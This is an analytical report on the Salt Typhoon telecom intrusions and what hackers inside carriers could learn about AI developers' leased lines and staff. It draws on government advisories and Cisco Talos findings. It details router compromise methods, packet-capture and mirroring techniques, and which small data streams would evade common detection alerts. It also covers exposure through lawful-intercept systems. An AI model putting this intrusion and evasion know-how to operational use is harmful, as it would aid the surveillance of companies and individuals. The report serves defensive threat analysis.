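# Salt Typhoon and what hacked telecom carriers can learn about AI developers

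## The intrusions and the data that carriers hold

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers who, according to the US government, work for the Chinese state and broke into telephone and internet carriers in the United States and elsewhere. China denies involvement. The intrusions became public in the second half of 2024. The hackers copied records of customers' calls, accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics, and copied some of the information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders. US officials say at least nine American carriers were breached.

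Carriers also lease lines to companies, including developers of large AI models, which need connections between their offices, their data centers and the internet. A careful developer encrypts what it sends over those lines so that the carrier cannot read it, but the carrier still knows a good deal about the lines themselves. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect US networks, made two joint statements on the intrusions in 2024, and neither mentions AI developers. Any account of what someone inside a carrier could learn about an AI developer therefore has to combine what investigators documented about the hackers' access with what the same access would show, in principle, about a customer that leases lines.

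### From the first intrusions to the count of victims

Accounts of when the intrusions began differ, partly because they date different things. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide*, a joint advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in August 2025 with CISA, the FBI and other partners across 13 countries, puts the start of the worldwide activity at 2021 or earlier. The Wall Street Journal's sources dated the intrusions into US carriers to the autumn of 2023, according to TechRadar's *Salt Typhoon attacks may have hit more US firms than previously thought*. *Lumen Blocks Salt Typhoon Hacker Group from Its Network*, from Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT), traces the activity back to 2019, but it treats Salt Typhoon as the same group as two others that security companies track under different names.

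A June 2022 report commissioned by CISA found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telecommunications networks, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). CISA kept the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon argues that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to impose security standards on phone companies and so prevent the hacks. His claim is hard to test. One of the weaknesses in the report was SS7, an old protocol that telephone networks use to exchange calls and messages, and a former official told Gallagher that the hackers used it for some early reconnaissance. But according to that official and a second one, the hackers did not get into the carriers that way, so closing the SS7 gaps alone would not have kept them out.

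The press reported the intrusions before the government confirmed them. In late August 2024 the Washington Post described a Chinese hacking group with access to at least two large US internet providers and several smaller ones, according to Security Boulevard's *China-Backed Salt Typhoon Targets U.S. Internet Providers* (2024). On 25 September the Wall Street Journal reported intrusions at several providers under the name Salt Typhoon. *China-linked hackers target US internet providers* (Mendoza, 2024) summarized that report the next day. The Journal's next report, on 5 October, named Verizon, AT&T and Lumen Technologies, and its sources believed that the hackers might have had access for months to equipment that carriers use for court-authorized wiretaps. According to The Standard's *Chinese hackers breached US court wiretap systems WSJ reports*, the Journal also said the hackers had reached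 "other tranches of internet traffic". That detail is the vaguest in the report, but it matters more than the wiretaps to a company that buys data lines rather than telephone service.

In the first official confirmation, on 25 October, FBI and CISA acknowledged that actors affiliated with China had gained unauthorized access to commercial telecommunications infrastructure, but did not name the companies or the group. Later accounts rely on their second statement, of 13 November. In it, FBI and CISA (2024) confirmed that the hackers had compromised several carriers and taken customer call records, the private communications of a limited number of people "primarily involved in government or political activity", and certain information that was subject to court-ordered requests by law enforcement.

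On 4 December 2024, Anne Neuberger, then the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber matters, told reporters that the campaign had compromised at least eight US carriers, as reported in Axios' *At least 8 U.S. telcos compromised in Chinese hack, White House says* (2024). She added a ninth on 27 December in an on-the-record press call (White House, 2024). The ninth was identified after the administration gave companies guidance on how to hunt for the hackers in their own networks, as Tucker notes in *A massive Chinese campaign just gave Beijing unprecedented access to private texts* (2024). The figure is therefore a minimum, since it counts only carriers that looked and found something. Gallagher still gave it as "at least nine" in November 2026.

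Neuberger also said the access gave the hackers the capability to "geolocate millions of individuals" and to "record phone calls at will" (Taipei Times, 2024). This is a much larger claim than the one in the November statement. The two are compatible only because she was describing what the hackers could have done, while the statement described what investigators had found them doing. Anything one might say about AI developers involves the same gap between what hackers could do and what they have been found doing.

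Figures for the intrusions outside the United States are less precise. In December 2024, officials spoke of "dozens" of affected countries. ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* (January 2026) gives a later figure of more than 80, which it attributes to an FBI advisory from September 2025. That figure counts countries in which the group hit organizations of any kind, so it isn't comparable to the count of nine American carriers.

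### Which carriers, and on whose word

The White House confirmed the number of carriers but withheld their names, according to Fortune's *AT&T says its network is now clear after Salt Typhoon hack* (2024). Taipei Times reports that unnamed officials had earlier alleged that Verizon, AT&T and Lumen were targeted. Two members of Congress publicly relied on "recent news reports" in their October 2024 letter to the three companies (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Letter to Verizon, AT&T, and Lumen Technologies Requesting Briefing*, 2024). The strongest evidence about any single carrier is therefore the carrier's own admission.

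On 28 December 2024, AT&T and Verizon both acknowledged that they had been breached, and each said that its network was now clear or the incident contained, Claims Journal (2024) reported. Verizon also admitted losing some call records, according to CRN's *Verizon Says It Has ‘Contained The Cyber Incident’*. Lumen confirmed that intruders had accessed parts of its systems, as Lyons wrote for The Register. Only journalists have named other companies. The Wall Street Journal added several in January 2025, citing unnamed sources, and SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) gives a longer list.

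| Carrier | Who says that hackers got in | What the carrier has acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | The carrier | Hackers targeted "a small number of individuals of foreign intelligence interest" (Fortune) |
| Verizon | The carrier | Hackers targeted a few prominent customers in government and politics (Claims Journal) and compromised a "small percentage" of customer call records (CRN) |
| Lumen | The carrier | Hackers accessed portions of its systems (Lyons) |
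| T-Mobile | The press; the carrier in part | Attempts to get in, with no access to sensitive customer data |
| Charter, Windstream, Viasat | The press only (SC Media) | No acknowledgement in these reports |
| Consolidated Communications | The press only (Wall Street Journal) | No acknowledgement in these reports |

Accounts of what happened at T-Mobile differ. In *An Update on Recent Cyberattacks Targeting the US Wireless Companies*, its chief security officer, Simon (2024), wrote that the company had detected attempts to infiltrate its systems but that the attackers reached no calls, voicemails or texts. He could not tell whether they were Salt Typhoon or a similar group. Fortune reported suspicious behavior on T-Mobile's routers, and SC Media later reported that the company had removed hackers from its network. These accounts are consistent if the hackers reached some equipment but no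 customer data, and whether that counts as a breach depends largely on the definition. Nobody has disclosed whether T-Mobile is one of the nine.

According to Simon, the attempts came from the network of a wireline provider connected to T-Mobile's. Carriers have to connect to one another to deliver traffic, so a customer who picks a well-defended carrier still depends to some degree on the security of the other carriers it connects to.

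### Attribution, denial and the trouble with names

The August 2025 advisory links the activity to at least three Chinese companies: Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong Information Technology and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie Network Technology. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, these companies provide cyber products and services to China's intelligence services, including multiple units of the People's Liberation Army and of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The US Treasury had already sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe in January 2025 for direct involvement in Salt Typhoon. The passage that names the companies gives no evidence for the link and does not specify which customer ordered which intrusion. Not everyone behind the campaign had been identified by April 2025, when the FBI (2025) was still asking the public for information about them and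 pointed to a US government reward of up to $10 million.

China has rejected the accusation from the start. After the October 2024 reports, its foreign ministry said it was not aware of the attack and that the United States had in the past "concocted a false narrative" to frame China, according to Reuters' *Chinese hackers breached US court wiretap systems* (2024). Chinese officials later called the allegations disinformation. When new reports in January 2026 tied the group to the hacking of congressional staff email, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed them as "unfounded speculation and accusations", as quoted in TechRadar's *Congressional staff emails hacked as part of Salt Typhoon campaign*. None of these denials address the specific claims about the three companies. The intelligence and security agencies of 13 governments support the accusation, which gives it considerable weight,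 though outsiders cannot check what those agencies know.

The name "Salt Typhoon" only partly matches the hackers described in the advisory. Security companies group intrusions that share servers, tools or habits, and give each group a name. Each company can group only the intrusions it has seen, usually on its own customers' machines, so two companies may define the same group differently. The agencies list five of these industry names (Salt Typhoon, OPERATOR PANDA, RedMike, UNC5807 and GhostEmperor) and state that their own findings only partly overlap with them. They instead use the term "APT actors". APT stands for advanced persistent threat, a common term for skilled intruders who stay in a network for a long time. CISA said it wanted to focus on "the behavior, not the alias".

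The advisory draws on investigations in several countries up to July 2025, and it covers government, transport, lodging and military networks as well as carriers. A technique it describes may therefore come from a carrier in Europe or from a hotel chain. The advisory is good evidence of what these hackers can do with a router, but weaker evidence that they did the same thing at AT&T or Lumen in 2024.

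### How a carrier network is built

Suppose an AI developer has an office in San Francisco and a data center in Texas, and leases a connection between them. At the office, the connection ends in a customer edge router, which the developer owns or the carrier manages for it. From there the traffic crosses local fiber to the provider edge router, a machine the carrier owns at the border of its network, where the lines of many customers connect. The provider edge router sends the traffic to the backbone, the large routers and long-distance fiber that carry all customers' traffic between cities. In Texas, the traffic leaves the backbone through another provider edge router and arrives at the data center's customer edge router.

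Besides routers, carriers run management systems. These include servers that check engineers' passwords before they can log in to a router, tools that read how much traffic each port has carried, archives of router settings, and databases of customers, circuits and bills. Telephone service needs its own equipment, such as the lawful-intercept systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps.

What an intruder can see depends on which system he has broken into. On a provider edge router, he finds each customer's traffic on its own port, with settings that usually identify the customer. On a backbone router, that traffic is mixed with the traffic of thousands of other customers, and he has to separate it from the rest. The management systems may give him no traffic, but they record which customer has which line, its endpoints and its capacity. They may also hold the passwords to the routers.

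The hackers described in the advisory concentrated on large backbone routers and on provider edge and customer edge routers. CISA adds that the edge routers are often difficult to monitor. The agencies say the hackers copied packets from the networks of specific customers of internet providers, but say only that they "may target" data such as subscriber information, customer records and metadata, network diagrams, inventories and device configurations. The advisory therefore shows AI developers that such hackers can single out one customer's traffic. It is plausible that the hackers also took the carrier's files on its business customers, but the advisory does not establish this.

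The hackers could also target the developer's own router. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, they may target edge devices regardless of who owns them, and they use the links between a provider and its customers to move from one network into the next.

### Content, metadata and the encrypted link

The content of a communication is what it conveys, such as the words of a phone call, the text of a message or a transferred file. Metadata is everything else about it, such as who contacted whom, when, from where, for how long and how much data they exchanged. A call record is a carrier's entry for a single call, with the phone numbers, time, duration and often the cell site. The close equivalent for internet traffic is a flow record, which a router can create to summarize a stream of packets. Each packet has a header with the sender's and receiver's addresses, followed by the data, and the flow record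 keeps the addresses, times and byte counts but drops the data.

Metadata is easy to take in bulk because it is compact and standardized, and carriers already store much of it for billing and maintenance. It also helps an intruder decide where to look next. Tucker reports that US officials believed the hackers first wanted to identify who owned which phone, and then to spy on the calls and texts of "government targets of interest". The same approach would suit an intruder interested in a company, who would need to find the company's lines before capturing anything on them.

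Encryption protects the content. The devices at the two ends of an encrypted link agree on a secret key. The sending device scrambles each packet with that key and adds a new header containing the receiving device's address, which the carrier's routers need to read to deliver the packet. The receiving device then unscrambles the rest. Someone who copies the packets on the way cannot read the scrambled data, provided that the encryption is sound and the keys are safe. The original header is usually scrambled too, which hides which machine in the office is talking to which machine in the data center and what program they are running.

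Even when a link is encrypted, an intruder in the carrier's network can see its two ends and the size, time and direction of each packet. He can add up the packet sizes to get the total traffic per minute or per day. Encryption also doesn't protect the carrier's own paperwork, which gives the street addresses of both sites, the capacity of the line, the order date and the name on the bill.

Even the crudest of these measurements, the interface counter, shows how heavily a link is used. The counter is a router's running total of bytes on one port. If a carrier reads it every five minutes on a link of 100 gigabits per second, the link can carry at most 3.75 terabytes between readings (100 gigabits per second times 300 seconds, divided by eight bits per byte). If the counter rises by 3 terabytes in that time, anyone who has the two readings can calculate, without copying any packets, that the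 link ran at 80 percent of its capacity on average.

Traffic analysis means drawing conclusions from such patterns without decrypting anything. Suppose the readings show a rise of this size every night at two o'clock, always from San Francisco to Texas. A scheduled job is the likely explanation, but a backup, a fresh copy of a training dataset and a transfer of system logs could all produce the same curve. More readings of the same counter will not distinguish them, so the analyst needs other evidence, such as the timing of traffic on a second link or a public announcement that fits the dates.

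## How the intruders collected traffic from carrier routers

To copy or measure a customer's traffic, the hackers first needed control of a router that carried it. Most of what the public knows about how they got that control comes from the joint advisory of August 2025 and a February 2025 report from Cisco Talos, the threat research group of Cisco, whose routers and switches feature heavily in the campaign. Both documents cover the hackers' methods at length but contain very little about the victims.

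### Getting in and staying in

NSA, CISA and FBI report that the hackers had "considerable success" with flaws that were already public. As of August 2025, the agencies had not seen the hackers use any zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the manufacturer has a fix. The agencies prioritize fixing five exploited flaws in products from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. The oldest dates from 2018, so at least some operators had left equipment unpatched for years.

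Cisco Talos, however, found that in all but one of the incidents it investigated, the hackers had logged in to Cisco devices with valid usernames and passwords. Talos could not always establish how they first obtained these credentials. In the remaining incident, they had probably used the 2018 flaw. Talos found no evidence for reports that the group was exploiting three other known Cisco flaws, but two of those three are on the agencies' list.

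The two accounts probably differ because they cover different cases. Talos wrote about American telecommunications companies, six months before the agencies published findings from several countries and industries. Cisco also has a commercial interest in showing that its products were not to blame, but the agencies found no zero-days, which supports Talos's statement that the campaign revealed no new Cisco flaws. The agencies call the hackers' means of entry a "critical information gap". A carrier that has installed every update may therefore still be vulnerable to someone who has an engineer's password.

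Once inside, the hackers looked for more passwords. A router keeps its settings in a configuration file, which often includes passwords in a form that is easy to reverse. Talos saw the hackers copy these files many times. The files also contain the names engineers give the router's ports, which Talos notes could help an attacker understand neighboring parts of the network. A provider edge router's settings usually identify each customer, so one such file might be enough to find an AI developer's line.

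The hackers kept their access largely by changing settings. They added their own addresses to the lists of machines allowed to connect, created new accounts and opened extra remote-access services on unusual ports. On some Cisco devices, they worked inside a small Linux environment that Cisco provides for running scripts and that operators rarely monitor closely. They also deleted logs. None of this requires much malware, so a carrier that scans only for malicious files could miss it. Talos found that in one case the hackers kept their access for more than three years.

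### From one carrier to the next, and on to the customer

Network equipment usually accepts connections more readily from nearby equipment than from unfamiliar sources, and the hackers exploited this. According to Cisco Talos, they repeatedly changed an internal address on a compromised switch and connected from that address to other devices, which accepted the connections because their access lists permitted that address. They also used a device at one telecommunications company to target a device at another. Talos believes that in several of these cases, the hackers used the first company's device only to reach the second company's.

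The 2022 report that CISA withheld had already warned that international interconnects, the links between carriers in different countries, could give attackers "trusted" access, according to CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*.

The hackers use links between a provider and its customers in the same way, and NSA, CISA and FBI say they can use even a device whose owner doesn't interest them to reach someone who does. Intruders who have hacked a carrier can therefore watch a company that leases its lines, and may be able to get into the company's network. An intruder who controls the provider edge router at one end of an AI developer's access line can send packets straight to the customer edge router at the other end. If that router accepts administrative logins from the carrier's side, the intruder needs only a working password or an unpatched flaw to take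 it over.

An intruder gains most from taking over the customer edge router if that router also encrypts the developer's traffic. He could then copy packets before the router encrypts them, and perhaps the keys as well. If the developer encrypts on a separate device behind the router, the intruder sees roughly what he could already see from the carrier's side, though he now has a foothold closer to the developer's own network. The risk is greater where the carrier manages the router, because the carrier's management systems must be able to log in to it, and an intruder who has reached those systems can log in the same way.

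Other hackers have attacked systems of this kind. Many companies connect their sites with SD-WAN, software that manages all the edge routers and the encrypted tunnels between them from one central controller. A group whose infrastructure overlaps considerably with that of Volt Typhoon, a different Chinese state-sponsored group, used a zero-day to break into Cisco SD-WAN controllers. It then installed malware that stole information about the controllers' sessions and the key material protecting the traffic, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026). With those keys and a copy of the packets, an intruder may be able to read traffic on a link that its owner believes is private. Clubic's *Pendant trois ans, des pirates chinois ont utilisé des routeurs piratés* reports that Volt Typhoon itself stole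 administrators' credentials from Versa Director, another network management product, which gave it a way to reach the customers of companies that used the product.

In the advisory, the agencies describe moving from a carrier into a customer's network as something the hackers do, but they neither name nor count the customers affected, so how often it happened is unknown. Attempts can also fail. When the security company Sygnia investigated Fire Ant, another group linked to China that broke into Cisco routers, it found scans and connection attempts aimed at other valuable networks but could not confirm that any had succeeded, according to The Tribune's *China-linked cyber group reportedly targets Cisco Routers*.

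### Three ways to copy a customer's packets

The hackers mostly copied traffic with functions that the routers already had. The simplest is packet capture, which engineers use to find faults. The router saves copies of passing packets in its memory, usually only those with a certain address or protocol. The engineer or intruder then exports them as a file. Packet capture suits small samples because the memory fills up quickly.

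Traffic mirroring continuously copies every packet on a chosen port to another port, where a recording device can collect it. Some routers can also wrap the copies in new packets and send them across the network to a distant machine, so the intruder needs no equipment in the carrier's building. Mirroring doesn't interrupt the original traffic, and the customer has no direct sign of it. The carrier can find the mirroring session by checking the router's settings, provided the router displays them accurately. The Tribune reports that Fire Ant's malware could alter what administrators saw, and that Sygnia's investigation began with a tunnel that did not appear in the router's normal configuration records.

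A third method is to change the routes so that the original packets pass through equipment the hackers control. NSA, CISA and FBI list route changes among the hackers' techniques. This is the riskiest of the three methods on a busy link, because the detour adds delay and any failure along it cuts the customer off.

The hackers also had their own packet capture tool, which Cisco Talos calls JumbledPath. An operator chose a Cisco device to capture from and an intermediate machine, or jump host, through which to reach it, so the target device would record a connection from the jump host rather than from the operator. The tool started the capture on the remote device, compressed and encrypted the result, and sent it back through a separate series of connections. Along the way, it tried to delete logs and impair logging. It could also reach devices with no direct connection to the public internet,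 which is how a careful carrier sets up its backbone routers.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Salt Typhoon Exploited Cisco Devices With Custom Tool* describes JumbledPath as a way to monitor traffic and "potentially steal sensitive data", which is a fair description of what the tool could do. But Talos does not specify which packets the hackers captured with it, so JumbledPath alone is not evidence that they were recording customers' traffic.

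### Administrators' logins or customers' traffic

The best-documented captures targeted the carriers' own administrators. When an engineer logs in to a router, the router usually checks the username and password with a central server, often through a protocol called TACACS+. Cisco Talos saw the hackers capture this and similar management traffic, and concluded that they were "almost certainly" trying to obtain more credentials.

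The packet-capture case study in the August 2025 advisory supports the same conclusion. It describes a router on which the hackers set a filter to capture only TACACS+ packets, saved them to a file and copied the file out. The filter would have excluded ordinary customer traffic. TACACS+ encrypts the body of each packet with a secret that the router and the server share. In at least one case, the router's configuration stored this secret in an easily reversible form, so anyone with both the configuration and the capture could decrypt the logins later. NSA, CISA and FBI judge that capturing these logins was probably the main objective.

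However, the case study covers only an early stage of one intrusion, because the hackers "were stopped before further actions could be taken". Hackers would likely steal logins at that stage whatever their final goal, because they need the logins to reach other routers. The thefts therefore don't show that these hackers had no interest in customers.

The agencies state briefly but directly that the hackers copied packets from the networks of specific customers. The advisory's appendix, which sorts the hackers' behavior into standard categories, lists this separately from captures made to obtain configurations and credentials, so the agencies evidently regard the two as different activities. They don't reveal who the customers were, how many there were, how long the captures ran or whether the traffic was encrypted.

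The agencies also don't know how the hackers chose what to collect. At the end of the advisory, they ask victims how the compromised devices "are tasked", and in particular how the hackers select traffic of interest. An AI developer therefore can't tell from the advisory whether the hackers would have selected traffic on its lines.

The agencies say that the hackers enabled traffic mirroring "in some instances", in a passage about moving from one network into another, and they separately list traffic in transit among the things the hackers may target. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, states more simply that Salt Typhoon enabled mirroring to exfiltrate data, meaning to take it out of the network. MITRE compiles its entries from published reports, so this is an interpretation of existing evidence, not a second observation. The advisory itself compiles techniques going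 back to 2021, and NSA says some of them may no longer be in regular use.

Together, the documents firmly establish that the hackers captured administrators' logins. They also establish, in general terms, that the hackers captured selected customers' traffic. Nothing in them suggests that the hackers recorded all the traffic on a carrier's routers.

### How the data left the carrier

The hackers often moved capture files out through tunnels, in which a router wraps packets inside other packets and sends them to a chosen address. Carriers use tunnels every day, so an extra one can look normal. In at least one instance, the hackers used tunnels to move data back to China, according to the NSA, CISA and the FBI.

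They also abused peering connections, the direct links between networks. Carriers often put few restrictions on traffic from peers, so stolen data can pass from one carrier to another undetected. Cisco Talos found that the hackers used some devices both to move between companies and as the first stop for outgoing data. To hide the transfers further, they sent data through machines that already handle a lot of traffic, such as proxies.

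The hackers used several custom programs to move encrypted archives to intermediate machines, where they prepared the archives for removal. One of these programs could also capture packets. The agencies warn that an established intrusion "will likely include recurring, large-scale exfiltration". They don't say how much data counts as "large-scale", and what the hackers could learn from a link between two AI data centers depends heavily on that amount.

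### What an intruder could take for months without notice

Suppose an AI developer leases a 400-gigabit-per-second link and keeps it full in one direction all day. The link carries 50 gigabytes per second, or 4.32 petabytes a day. To copy all of this traffic as it passes, an intruder would need another 400 gigabits per second of capacity all the way out of the carrier's network. The carrier would very probably notice, if only because its other customers' traffic would slow down. If the link is properly encrypted, the intruder also couldn't read the copied data.

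An intruder might keep only the start of each packet, which contains the outer addresses. Together with the packet's time and length, that is enough for traffic analysis. If the average packet is 1,000 bytes, the link carries 50 million packets a second. Keeping 64 bytes of each produces about 276 terabytes a day, which still requires a steady 25.6 gigabits per second to move. Keeping only eight bytes per packet, to record its time and size, still leaves about 35 terabytes a day to move.

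A router's own memory falls far short of this. In the advisory's case study, the hackers set the size of the capture buffer to 100, with no unit given. If that means megabytes, the full traffic of this link would fill it in two thousandths of a second. A buffer of that size has plenty of room for engineers' logins.

Interface counters, by contrast, produce very little data. Each reading consists of two eight-byte running totals, one for each direction of traffic. One reading every five minutes adds up to 288 readings a day, or 4,608 bytes. In the longest case that Talos describes, the hackers stayed for three years. An intruder could copy the complete series of readings for that period in about 5 megabytes, roughly the size of one photograph.

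Flow records are also small when the link is encrypted, because the router logs a single encrypted tunnel instead of many separate conversations. If the router writes a 50-byte record every minute for each direction, a day's records total 144 kilobytes. A developer that splits its traffic over 100 parallel tunnels would still generate only about 14 megabytes a day.

| Data taken from a full 400-gigabit link | Amount per day | Average speed needed to remove it |
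|---|---|---|
| Full copy of every packet | 4.32 petabytes | 400 gigabits per second |
| First 64 bytes of every packet | about 276 terabytes | 25.6 gigabits per second |
| Time and size of every packet (8 bytes) | about 35 terabytes | 3.2 gigabits per second |
| Flow records for one encrypted tunnel | about 144 kilobytes | 13 bits per second |
| Interface counter, read every five minutes | under 5 kilobytes | less than 1 bit per second |

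An intruder could therefore send out copies of counters and flow records for months or years with little risk that anyone would notice the volume. The same is true of configuration files and customer records, which are small and change slowly. The intruder could also take short samples of packets. One second of packet beginnings from the full link is 3.2 gigabytes, which could be sent out slowly overnight. A continuous copy of the link, or even of just its packet beginnings, would be very hard to hide.

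Traffic on smaller lines is easier to copy. An office connection that averages 100 megabits per second carries about 1 terabyte a day, and the first 64 bytes of each packet total about 69 gigabytes. Sending those bytes out of the network takes 6.4 megabits per second, about as much as a video stream. An intruder might plausibly collect the size and timing of every packet over a long period for an office, unlike for a link between data centers.

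The usual detection methods are more likely to catch bulk copying than the reading of counters. Cisco Talos advises operators to watch flow records for unusual changes in volume, which may well reveal bulk copying but would not reveal a few kilobytes of counter readings a day. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend alerts whenever someone starts a packet capture, sets up mirroring or changes a router's settings remotely. Reading a counter changes nothing on the router, so it would not trigger these alerts. The agencies also recommend that routers answer requests for counter readings only from approved machines. This would stop an outsider from reading the counters directly, but not an intruder who has taken over the carrier's own monitoring server, which is an approved machine and may already hold years of readings.

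There is some evidence that the hackers came close to collecting this data. The agencies report that the hackers queried the routers' management information base, the set of values that a router makes available to monitoring tools. Those values normally include interface counters. But the agencies say the purpose was to learn about the network and its devices. A single counter reading gives only a running total, and the advisory contains no sign that the hackers took repeated readings to track changes in a customer's traffic.

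The clearest example of flow record theft involves Static Tundra, a Russian group linked to the Federal Security Service (FSB). Cisco Talos reports that the group stole flow records from compromised systems, which revealed the sources and destinations of traffic that might interest it. The group also set up tunnels that redirected selected traffic to its own machines. This shows that state hackers consider flow records worth stealing, but it is not evidence that Salt Typhoon took them.

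No public source shows that the hackers took interface counters or flow records for any AI developer's links. But the hackers routinely deleted logs, and reading this data leaves few traces, so investigators might not have found such a theft if it happened.

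## What wiretap systems and call records show about a company and its staff

The thefts that the FBI and CISA confirmed in November 2024 all concern people and their communications, not the data lines that companies lease. Similar thefts could expose an AI developer's engineers, lawyers and executives, who use the same phone networks as everyone else. Carriers keep records of their calls whether or not the company encrypts its data lines. Occasionally, a carrier may also hold a court order to tap one of their phones.

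### How a court-ordered wiretap runs

Investigators once tapped a phone by attaching a wire to its line. Digital switches and mobile phones made this harder, so in 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). The law requires carriers to be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and provide them to the government "pursuant to a lawful authorization", in the words of a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) summary on vLex. Carriers must have the equipment ready when a wiretap order arrives, but CALEA gives the police no new power to order one.

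Criminal investigators must show a judge probable cause before they can listen to calls. To collect only the numbers and times, they need a pen register order for outgoing calls or a trap-and-trace order for incoming ones, and both are much easier to get. The agency sends the order to the carrier, whose authorized employees enter it in the lawful-intercept system. An entry typically contains the target's phone number, the type of surveillance, the start and end dates, and the place to send the results.

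The system then starts collecting at an intercept access point, a place in the carrier's network through which the target's communications pass. It produces one stream of content, such as the sound of a call, and a separate stream of call-identifying information, which the U.S. Code's *Interception of Digital and Other Communications* chapter defines as information that identifies the "origin, direction, destination, or termination" of each communication.

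The agency needs to match the two streams, so the FCC's rule, which FindLaw reproduces, sets limits on timing. The carrier must send each call-identifying message within eight seconds at least 95 percent of the time, and its time stamps must be accurate to within 200 milliseconds. The carrier must also be able to report when someone joins or leaves a conference call, and which digits the target presses after another carrier's service has picked up the call. The industry standard J-STD-025 describes how to do all this. It is voluntary, but following it satisfies much of the law, so carriers' systems are likely to resemble one another. An intruder who has learned how one system works would find the next easier to learn.

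Both streams end at the agency's own equipment, away from the carrier's premises. At the FBI, that equipment is the Digital Collection System Network, which the bureau uses to manage court-authorized wiretaps and foreign intelligence surveillance requests, according to HSToday's *FBI Labels China-Linked Hack of Surveillance System a “Major Cyber Incident”*. Information about a wiretap is therefore on at least two networks, the carrier's and the agency's.

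CALEA requires carriers to carry out interceptions "unobtrusively" and to protect information about the government's interceptions (quoted in FCC, 1999). Neither the target nor most of the carrier's employees are supposed to know about a wiretap.

CALEA doesn't apply to services that carry communications for private networks, so a carrier doesn't have to build a wiretap function into an AI developer's private link between an office and a data center. Lawful-intercept systems expose the developer mainly through its employees' phones and through ordinary internet connections, which the FCC later brought under the law.

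### What the hackers copied from the wiretap systems

An intruder in a lawful-intercept system could copy the list of targets and the results of existing wiretaps, such as recordings and lists of calls. With enough control, the intruder could also add a new target and have the carrier's equipment tap that person. The public evidence is much stronger for some of these possibilities than for others.

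When the FBI and CISA confirmed the theft, they described the stolen information as "subject to U.S. law enforcement requests". Literally, this means the information investigators had asked for, such as call data, but the wording is loose enough to include the requests themselves. CNA adds that US officials have alleged the theft of "telephone audio intercepts", but it's unclear whether these were recorded for the police or by the hackers.

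Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reports that access to the lawful-intercept systems allowed the hackers to target the calls of major political figures directly. That would mean they used the carriers' wiretap equipment for their own purposes. FBI and CISA list the private communications and the court-order information as separate losses and don't explain how the hackers captured the communications. The hackers could have captured some of them by copying traffic from routers, as described in Section 2, so Nextgov/FCW's claim is plausible but unconfirmed.

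The most serious question for counterintelligence is whether the hackers also saw warrants under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which the government uses against suspected spies and other agents of foreign powers. In his Senate subcommittee testimony, *Communications Networks Safety and Security*, Lewis, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said the operation would allow China to see FISA orders sent to carriers and so learn "which of its agents had been detected". But he made clear that he was judging from initial reporting while the investigation was still under way. The November statement mentions law enforcement requests but not intelligence warrants, so it neither supports nor contradicts him.

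A later breach exposed similar data on the law enforcement side of wiretapping. On 17 February 2026, the FBI began investigating abnormal activity on one of its surveillance systems. According to a source cited in *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network* (Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2026), the FBI used the system to manage wiretaps and foreign intelligence surveillance warrants. Later accounts describe a narrower system. Two people told Nextgov/FCW that it stored pen register and trap-and-trace data and that the breach exposed phone numbers of people under surveillance. The accounts are compatible if the first source meant the whole Digital Collection System Network and the later ones meant the component that the intruders reached, which HSToday identifies as DCS-3000.

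The Justice Department's notice to Congress also said the system contained personal information about the subjects of investigations, according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The FBI has said on the record that the intruders got in through a third party. Greig's *FBI investigating ‘suspicious activities’ on agency network following February incident* reports that a letter to Congress allegedly identified that party as an internet provider that worked for the bureau.

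The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected Chinese link, but Nextgov/FCW could not confirm one, and Reid and colleagues found it unclear whether the incident was connected to Salt Typhoon. Whoever was responsible, the breach is evidence of how sensitive this data is. The intruders reached a collection of surveillance targets' phone numbers, and the Justice Department considered this a "major incident" even though the system was unclassified and, as far as the public knows, the intruders heard no calls.

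### What a list of targets would tell Beijing

A foreign intelligence service can use a list of phone numbers even without names, because it already knows the numbers its own agents use and only needs to search for them. John Fokker, a former Dutch police official who now works for the security company Trellix, told Nextgov/FCW that a foreign service could learn "who they need to cut ties with" from such data. Pen register data also shows whom each target calls, so the service could see which of its other contacts investigators might have noticed.

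In a hypothetical case, the FBI suspects an engineer at an AI developer of copying training code for a company in China. It obtains a pen register order for the engineer's mobile phone in March and a wiretap order for the same phone in May. An intruder with access to the carrier's lawful-intercept system finds the phone number, the type and date of each order, and perhaps the FBI office that receives the results.

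If the engineer works for Chinese intelligence, the service can take the entry as a warning, because the step from a pen register to a wiretap suggests that the FBI's case has become stronger. It can then break off contact, tell the engineer to destroy evidence or help him leave the country. If the engineer is stealing for a private company without the service's knowledge, the service has found someone with access to valuable code who is willing to steal it. Even if he is innocent, the service may learn that the FBI is taking a possible theft from this developer seriously, perhaps before the developer's own staff hear of it.

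Each of these conclusions depends on information outside the entry. The lawful-intercept system doesn't need to record what crime the FBI suspects, so the same engineer could be a target in a tax case. The intelligence service must also connect the number to a person and an employer, which is easy with the carrier's subscriber records and harder without them.

A phone number's absence from a carrier's wiretap list is weaker evidence than its presence. The list covers only that carrier's customers, and investigators can watch a suspect without tapping his phone, for example by following him or obtaining his emails from the company that hosts them. An intelligence service that treated a missing number as proof of safety could make a serious mistake.

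The developer can do very little about this exposure. The record belongs to the carrier and the FBI, and the developer may not know that an investigation exists.

### Stolen call records, captured calls and location

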